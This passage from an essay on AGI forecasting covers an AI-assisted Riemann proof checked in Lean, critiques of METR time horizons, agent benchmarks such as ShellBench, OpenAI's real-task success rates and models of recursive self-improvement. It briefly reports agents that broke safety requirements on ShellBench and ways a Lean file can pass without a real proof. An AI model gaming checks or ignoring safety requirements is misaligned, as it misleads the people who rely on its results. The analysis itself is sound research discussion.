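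This answers the claim that the forecast has no meaning. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* accepts the charter's definition as a target for a company that sells automation, but doubts that it is an account of intelligence. The definition also brings in a new problem, because what counts as valuable changes. If machines made translation nearly free, translation would become a smaller part of the economy, and the work that only people could do would become a larger part. Machines could then take over one occupation after another without ever reaching "most" of the valuable work. A forecaster can fix this by listing the occupations and their shares of the economy in a particular year, and then asking how many of them machines can do.

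### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a test that does not depend on any definition of intelligence, since mathematicians agree on what would count as solving a famous problem. Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, each of which has a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

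The zeros matter because they control how regularly prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than about:

√x × ln x / 25

For x = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is 78,628, so the error is only 130. People had checked a great many cases, but no number of cases proves that the limit always holds.

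On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. The announcement followed six months of remarkable results. Understanding AI dates the start of this period to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry.

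The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians had tried to establish whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach an infinite speed. This problem and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described the progress he and Alpöge had made on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* adds that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempt after hearing rumours that Anthropic was close. Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger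 result on 20 November, but according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which that proof depends.

On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, along with hundreds of other results. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. The full hypothesis lowers that number to 1/2. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the results included 90 of the top 500 open problems, and that OpenAI spent about three hours of computing on an average question. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see a proof of quasi-Riemann in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he calls the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

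Few people had expected it so soon. Zvi notes that forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July, though many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said 35 days beforehand that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI for years, so companies cannot have picked it afterwards to suit their models.

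### What Lean checks

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which people write mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. A Lean proof has to include the steps that a textbook proof leaves out as obvious. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, a German report from 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said that people need days or even weeks to turn a one-page textbook proof into code. Alpöge's code is probably longer than all the Lean code people had written before it.

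The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three ways in which a file can pass without proving the result in its title. The writer may have added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or left a placeholder for a skipped step. Or the file may state an easier result that resembles the famous conjecture.

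The people who checked the proof looked for all of these. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to fit his proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to a Chinese-language report, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026). He also ran the proof through independent checkers, one of which took about 28 minutes, according to a report from Japan, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026).

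On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers they used have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every such family.

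Some doubters were not persuaded. Andrei Konyaev, a mathematician at Moscow State University, told Kommersant's *Задача на миллион* that people often make mistakes when they translate a problem into Lean, so that the code does not prove the intended statement. This is a real risk in general, but using Mathlib's existing statement largely removes it here. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes how a claim of a fatal flaw spread among AI sceptics, and notes that experts have found nothing wrong. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this is not a sign that it doubts the proof, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

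### Who did what

Alpöge steered the work, at least at first. His note covers the period from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to the generalised proof on 16 November. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of some kind, Stepanov built a function that equals zero at each of them several times over, in the way that (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has m zeros at each of N points, then:

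N × m ≤ D

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with 50 zeros at each point can have at most 20 such points. The method therefore needs many repeated zeros, which mathematicians find by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long a chain of operations called theta lifts should be, where each lift acts as one repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts.

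It is unclear how much credit Alpöge and Claude each deserve. Alpöge has not released his prompts or said how much computing power he used. He had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and few people could have guided Claude as he did. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a New York Times report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. The comparison is imperfect, because Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

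Nobody else fully understands the proof either. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that he expects the proof to satisfy him but does not yet understand why the hypothesis is true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated an explanatory draft, but as of early December no journal had published a complete account for human readers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that mathematics is about why something is true and that the proof does not explain this at all, and Andrew Granville of Montréal calls what Alpöge released "garbled". These criticisms concern how the proof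 is presented and do not show that the result is wrong.

### Discovery, or only checking?

According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, a Swedish report, Meta's AI chief Wang took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is near, and wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb simple homework compared with the Riemann hypothesis. On this view, a machine that can find what generations of mathematicians missed can also make original discoveries in other fields.

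Konyaev thinks AI has succeeded in mathematics only by finding counterexamples or by finishing proofs that people nearly had. The results on the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures were counterexamples, but the Riemann proof fits neither description. The only nearby human attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, takes a completely different approach. Alpöge and Claude built on earlier ideas, as mathematicians always do, but the final step was not a formality.

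A better sceptical reading is that AI succeeds where a machine can check the answer. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of being right, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts is right is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

A solver that is nearly always wrong can therefore be almost sure of success if a perfect checker picks out the right answers, about three in 3,000. The solver couldn't identify them without the checker. A checker also helps companies train their models, but it doesn't supply the ideas. No blind search would have found 17 million lines of valid argument, so Claude must have become good at judging which mathematical ideas are worth trying. It is still unclear whether that judgement extends to fields where nothing corrects it so quickly.

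| What to look for | If original discovery is within reach | If success depends on machine checking |
|---|---|---|
| Famous open problems in mathematics | AI solves many more | AI solves many more |
| New questions and concepts | Researchers adopt ones that AI proposed | People still supply nearly all of them |
| Sciences with slow experiments | AI's theories hold up unusually often | AI does far worse than in mathematics |
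| Work with no agreed right answer | AI soon catches up with good professionals | AI improves slowly and stays uneven |
| Guidance by experts | Less necessary with each new model | Still necessary wherever checks are missing |

Solving another Millennium Problem would not help to decide between these readings, since both predict it. Work like Riemann's in 1859 would come closer to deciding between them. He saw that the zeros of an obscure function govern the distribution of the primes and asked where those zeros lie, and no program could have marked that question right or wrong. Alpöge and Claude, by contrast, began with a question that people had refined for 167 years.

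Claude's failure to explain its work fits the sceptical reading, because there is no automatic test for a clear explanation. Alpöge called its written account an "unreadable travesty" of slop. But the failure is weak evidence, because the best human specialists cannot explain the proof yet either.

The sceptical reading is also less reassuring than it sounds. Yudkowsky, who finds the proof alarming, claims only that its methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. A machine could be useless at planning a wedding and still write excellent software, find weaknesses in computer systems and design faster chips, because a computer can do much of the checking in those three tasks.

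## Doubt that test scores carry over to real work

A computer can check a proof or a program, but it cannot check whether a lawyer gave good advice or a manager hired the right person. Much paid work is like this. Many sceptics therefore doubt that machines will soon match people at their jobs, even though they accept that AI does well on tests. Some think AI can do much less in a real workplace than its scores suggest. Others think society will need decades to put even very capable AI to use.

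### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will change the world only as fast as people learn to use it. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

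They divide the path from a discovery to a changed economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Invention can move very fast, since it needs little besides researchers and computers. Building a product takes longer. Before a hospital can rely on a model that reads scans, somebody has to connect it to patient records, try it on real patients and learn when it fails. Adoption is slowest, because organisations have to train staff, rewrite contracts and decide who pays when the machine is wrong.

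Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else where it was. Output rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

If the later stages take most of the time, faster invention makes little difference to the total. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a method takes two years to invent, five to turn into products and twenty to spread through the economy. AI that made invention ten times faster would shorten the whole process from 27 years to about 25.

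Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference in July. He thinks it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and hopes that people and AI will together form a "co-superintelligence".

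This is a large exception, because many believers expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan's disagreement with them therefore depends on his claim that even the products of self-improving AI would spread slowly. The comparison with electricity may also exaggerate the delay. A factory owner had to buy motors and move walls, whereas a new model can reach users online the day it is released, and a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start. Courts, hospitals and banks will still adopt AI slowly, partly because of legal requirements.

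Early evidence fits the slow view. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to records of their pay and hours. Chatbots were widely used in the 11 occupations studied, but users saved only about 3% of their working time, and the economists detected no effect on pay or hours. Those chatbots could not carry out long tasks on their own, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030 also point to gradual adoption.

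### What the time horizon leaves out

Sceptics who doubt the scores themselves have focused on METR's time horizon, because so many forecasts extrapolate it. Witkin takes his first criticism from METR's own paper, which lists five ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every answer, so the tasks require little judgement about what a good answer would be. None involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few require the agent to ration a scarce resource, and very few punish a single mistake. The task's environment changes little unless the agent changes it.

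Someone organising a product launch faces most of these difficulties at once. She has a budget, her suppliers and rivals make their own decisions, and one wrong email to a customer can do lasting damage.

METR's researchers also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. That figure dates from early 2025, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The researchers found no clear sign that models were improving more slowly on messier tasks than on tidier ones. If this continues, messiness is a reason to push back the predicted dates but does not refute the forecasts.

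Witkin also suspects that models had been trained on some of the answers. METR's main collection of software tasks, HCAST, supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are probably in the models' training data. Witkin identified most of the groups of tasks that METR used and estimated that nearly two thirds of them carried some risk of this. Memorised answers would overstate a model's horizon, and would also overstate the rate of growth if newer models had memorised more of them.

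Witkin's criticism of the human times is partly right. METR had about three successful attempts per task, many of them by people its staff knew professionally, which is a small and unrepresentative sample. Witkin also argues that paying these people by the hour rewarded them for being slow, which would make the models' horizons too long. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone who earned $50 an hour got an extra $200 for being the fastest and only $50 for taking an hour longer, so anyone with a chance of winning had good reason to hurry. If people were equally slow on short and long tasks, their times would move the whole trend up without changing how fast it rises.

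Marcus objects most to the 50% success rate, because he thinks unreliability is the main weakness of such systems. The formula for METR's curve gives an idea of how much this matters. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons, at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%, fit a k of 1. If the curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, the model's horizons would be:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
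|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and Marcus points out that METR has published no data at 95% or 99%. A few faulty tasks would make such figures meaningless. But the table shows how the same model can seem ready to replace an engineer for two days or barely ready to work alone for ten minutes, depending on the success rate required.

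The success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how easily someone can check its work. A reader replied to Marcus that 50% success is very useful to a researcher who keeps the good results and throws away the rest, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer. Suppose a task takes a worker eight hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If she needs one hour to check the agent's work, and does the task herself when it has failed, she spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours and saves three. If checking takes five hours, she spends an average of nine, one more than if she had not used the agent. Checking a program may take minutes, but checking a legal opinion can take nearly as long as writing one.

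METR staff warn against relying on the latest horizons. Its researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR later corrected the estimate to 12 hours.) Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also thinks many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

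Marcus calls the extrapolation of such trends the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that weighed 7.5 pounds at birth and doubled in weight every four months would weigh a trillion pounds at age twelve. We know from experience that babies stop growing, but nobody has seen an earlier technology of this kind reach its limit. The comparison shows that the growth must stop at some point. Believers can accept this, because about seven more doublings would be enough to reach year-long tasks.

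### Tests in messier conditions

Some newer tests are designed to reproduce the disorder of ordinary work. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation introduced ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks developed with Hugging Face, Red Hat, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Parsewave. Agents get short requests and must find what they need in emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents with leading models failed to complete four in ten tasks on average.

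UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the workspaces also contained outdated information and phishing attempts, which are messages meant to trick the reader into giving something away. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. About one in ten attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

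The testers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Consistency matters because two very different kinds of agent can have the same average score. If an agent always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, its user can learn which tasks to give it. An agent with an independent 60% chance at every task will complete a given task three times in a row only 22% of the time, so its user has to keep checking its work.

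The harness, meaning the software around the model, affected scores on ShellBench, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's model Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. A company may therefore get much better results from the same model by improving the harness, and some of the failures may disappear quickly. ShellBench is also too new to show a trend.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes stranger experiments: simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

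### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Records of actual work can be used instead of tests that imitate it. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, it published similar figures for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes for Google.

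Benchmark scores had suggested much longer time horizons. The rule of thumb that links the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as high, and six hours for Google, 41 times as high. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. In October they were 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. METR's curve passes through both results if the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and k is about 0.66. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is:

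2.2 hours / 4^(1/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

This happens to equal Naam's figure, although it includes no adjustment. It is only a rough confirmation, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

Naam made his adjustment because some requests were probably ambiguous or impossible, and because the agents' tools sometimes failed. If 10% of the tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent that succeeded at 80% of the others would succeed at 72% overall. The fitted curve reaches that rate at about 32 minutes, which would become the 80% horizon. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be about 56 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about ninefold. OpenAI's September post gave no count of such tasks, so the size of Naam's adjustment is a matter of judgement.

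Other features of the data may favour the agents. In September OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which were probably among the messiest. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that post also needed a person to intervene at least once. The task lengths are uncertain too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that they are estimates of human effort. METR, by contrast, times people on many of its tasks.

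Part of the gap probably comes from this difference in timing. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, a task it counts as 16 minutes long might take more than two hours on METR's scale, leaving only about a threefold gap. But even if this explains much of the gap, the agents are no better at OpenAI's work. A forecast of when AI will do a project that takes OpenAI's researchers a month still has to be based on how long those researchers take.

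### How long a delay this implies

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, since 2^5 = 32. If the horizon for real tasks doubles every four months, as the benchmark horizon does, it will reach any given length about 20 months later. Google's 41-fold gap gives a delay of about 21 months. The delay is longer if the horizon for real tasks grows more slowly. The table shows when agents would complete month-long projects (167 hours) 80% of the time, counting from October 2026.

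| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate, about 9 hours | 4 months | Early 2028 |
| Real tasks, 16 minutes | 4 months | Late 2029 |
| Real tasks, 16 minutes | 7 months | Early 2032 |
| Real tasks, 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

Naam argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. The rough curve supports him. Fitting it to OpenAI's March rates of 23% and 13% as well gives an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 minutes to 16 over seven months. At that rate it would double every 19 months, the slowest case in the table.

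The result is very different for a 50% success rate. On the same fitted curves, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. At that pace, agents would complete half of month-long projects by the middle of 2029. Agents also succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. This comparison doesn't depend on the curves, and it implies that the length of task agents could do at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months.

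The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. This would make sense if the remaining failures on short tasks have little to do with length, such as when an agent misunderstands a vague request, lacks a password or runs into a broken tool. Such problems could persist for years, or a company could remove many of them by improving its own systems. The growth rate at 80% is also the less reliable of the two, because these calculations use no data from tasks shorter than two hours.

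A change in what researchers delegate could distort both trends. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learned which tasks suited the agents and did the rest themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they instead handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement.

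Results depend heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
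| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for writing code, the area where benchmark scores have risen fastest. This supports the sceptics by suggesting that test scores carry over imperfectly to real work even within software. Longer tasks could explain part of the difference, since watching a training run may require less work than rewriting a large system. Across broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

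### Trials with software developers

A success rate does not show how much time an agent saves, because people also spend time writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. A randomised trial is the best way to measure the saving. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

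Other trials had found gains. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The participants in METR's trial knew their own code unusually well, so they needed less help. Both studies used much weaker tools than those of late 2026.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February alongside those of the first trial:

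| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR does not trust the newer figures, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work properly. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

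Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it, while the other eight take five hours each either way. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the two large tasks out of the trial because she dreads doing them by hand, the researchers will find no saving. METR thinks such choices affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority probably included those with the most to gain.

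Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about the tools of early 2025 and about how badly people judge their own speed. Sceptics who cite it as evidence about present tools are relying on a result that METR considers out of date.

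One remedy is to give everyone the same task instead of letting them choose. METR did this in its small pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. But a fixed task that suits an experiment is likely to be tidy and self-contained, which brings back the problem Witkin raised.

### Slow adoption and real ability

Believers reply that slow adoption reveals little about what AI can do. In 1900 electric motors could already drive looms, but few factory owners had reorganised their buildings to take advantage of them. If AGI appeared tomorrow, most firms would still be using this year's software next spring. Slow adoption is therefore likely whether AGI is near or far off, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence that machines will soon match people. It is much better evidence about how soon society will change.

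The reply does not apply to the figures from OpenAI, because researchers there do use the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, yet the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Those failures are evidence about the agents' ability, or at least about their ability within the company's present systems.

A model with a low success rate can still be very useful. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. Researchers can often tell quickly whether an experiment has worked, so they can tolerate many failures. The company that builds the models can also use them before anyone else, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not hold back AI research.

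Performance on real work can also keep improving while it lags behind benchmarks. Someone who accepts all of Naam's figures could still expect agents to complete month-long projects reliably by late 2029, provided the horizon on real tasks grows as fast as the horizon on benchmarks. If agents had reached a limit, their success on real tasks would have stopped rising, but OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October.

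The lag could grow, however, and this is the strongest part of the sceptics' case. An agent in training can attempt a one-hour programming exercise thousands of times, because a computer can score each attempt immediately. A project that takes months, depends on other people and has no agreed measure of success gives the agent very little to learn from. Progress on such work will be slower unless agents can transfer what they learn on short, easily scored tasks. OpenAI could test whether they do by giving every new model the same sample of its researchers' old requests, including the vague ones.

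## Doubt that AI will speed up its own development

AI companies can use their own models to build better ones even if adoption elsewhere is slow, and believers expect progress to accelerate as each model helps build the next. Sceptics reply that research has many steps, and that the steps AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than everyone at every intellectual task would also be the best designer of machines, and that its successors would be better designers still. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make.

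The argument leaves open how long each round takes and how much it achieves. If a runner improves every year, but by half as much as the year before, her total improvement will never exceed twice that of the first year. An explosion requires rounds that get shorter or improvements that get larger.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's loop as a process that can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers together, as long as the improvements from one round help with the next. It need not be one program rewriting its own code. The paper also notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself establish such a loop. A laboratory could, for example, have a model write all its reports without getting any result sooner.

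*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. Each system has to help build one that is better at improving AI, meaning that it needs less work to make a similar advance or gets further with the same resources. These gains have to continue across a series of systems, so one unusually fast year would not be enough.

### The slowest step

Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by a factor of:

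1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A project might take 12 weeks, with six spent writing code and six waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the coding takes half a week, but the waiting still takes six. The project then takes six and a half weeks, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that share goes 12 times faster | Total speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
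|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

In the first row, even an infinitely fast programmer could only double the pace. The economist Charles Jones makes the same point about whole economies. *AI anxiety* reports that he compares their interdependent parts to connected pipes, where the narrowest pipe determines the flow.

The formula assumes that nobody reorganises the work. But a researcher who spends half her time waiting for training runs has a strong incentive to look for smaller experiments that answer the same questions, and AI can help her find them. The share of the work that AI speeds up can also grow. Raising it from 50% to 80% in the table increases the overall speedup more than making the coding infinitely fast. Sceptics therefore need to show that some steps will stay slow, and they usually point to limited computing power.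 New chip factories take years to build, so a fast intelligence explosion would have to come mainly from better software running on a limited supply of chips.

Economists describe the question with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. One common formula, with computing power and research labour given equal weight, is:

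output = (½ × computing^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where the elasticity is 1/(1 − r)

Suppose AI increases research labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, output rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used two models and got opposite answers. In the simpler model, labour could replace computing power fairly well. The other accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to work on the best models, and in that one labour could not. Four companies are a small sample, and none of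 them had anything like a hundred times more labour for the same number of chips. The data don't settle whether computing power will be a bottleneck or whether extra labour could get around it.

Some work also has to be done one step at a time. A thousand copies of an AI researcher can test a thousand ideas at once, but none can yet test an idea that depends on a result due next week. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell on how such limits could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

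### Ideas that get harder to find

Research may also slow down because people make the easy discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort has risen across many industries, products and firms while the progress from each unit of effort has fallen. If AI follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more research than the last. Better AI would also supply more research, so progress would speed up only if that supply grew faster than the amount each improvement requires.

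The condition is easiest to state if AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. Let a doubling of AI's capability at research mean that it does twice as much research each month, and suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far yields r doublings of capability. The next doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, but the AI works twice as fast:

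time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

The loop accelerates on its own only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of capability. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of capability needs twice as much research as the last, but the research also goes twice as fast, so progress stays exponential. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

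| Doublings of capability per doubling of research (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less | 2.8 years |
| 1.25 | 13% less | 3.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 years |

Real companies also depend on people and chips, which weakens the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. If doubling capability raises the amount of research by only half a doubling, and each doubling of research yields 1.5 doublings of capability, then each doubling of capability leads to only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of a further doubling. Because this is below 1, the loop cannot sustain an acceleration, even though doubling research more than doubles capability.

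Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse the loop this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiplying the strengths of the links around each circuit. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI could become very good at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work.

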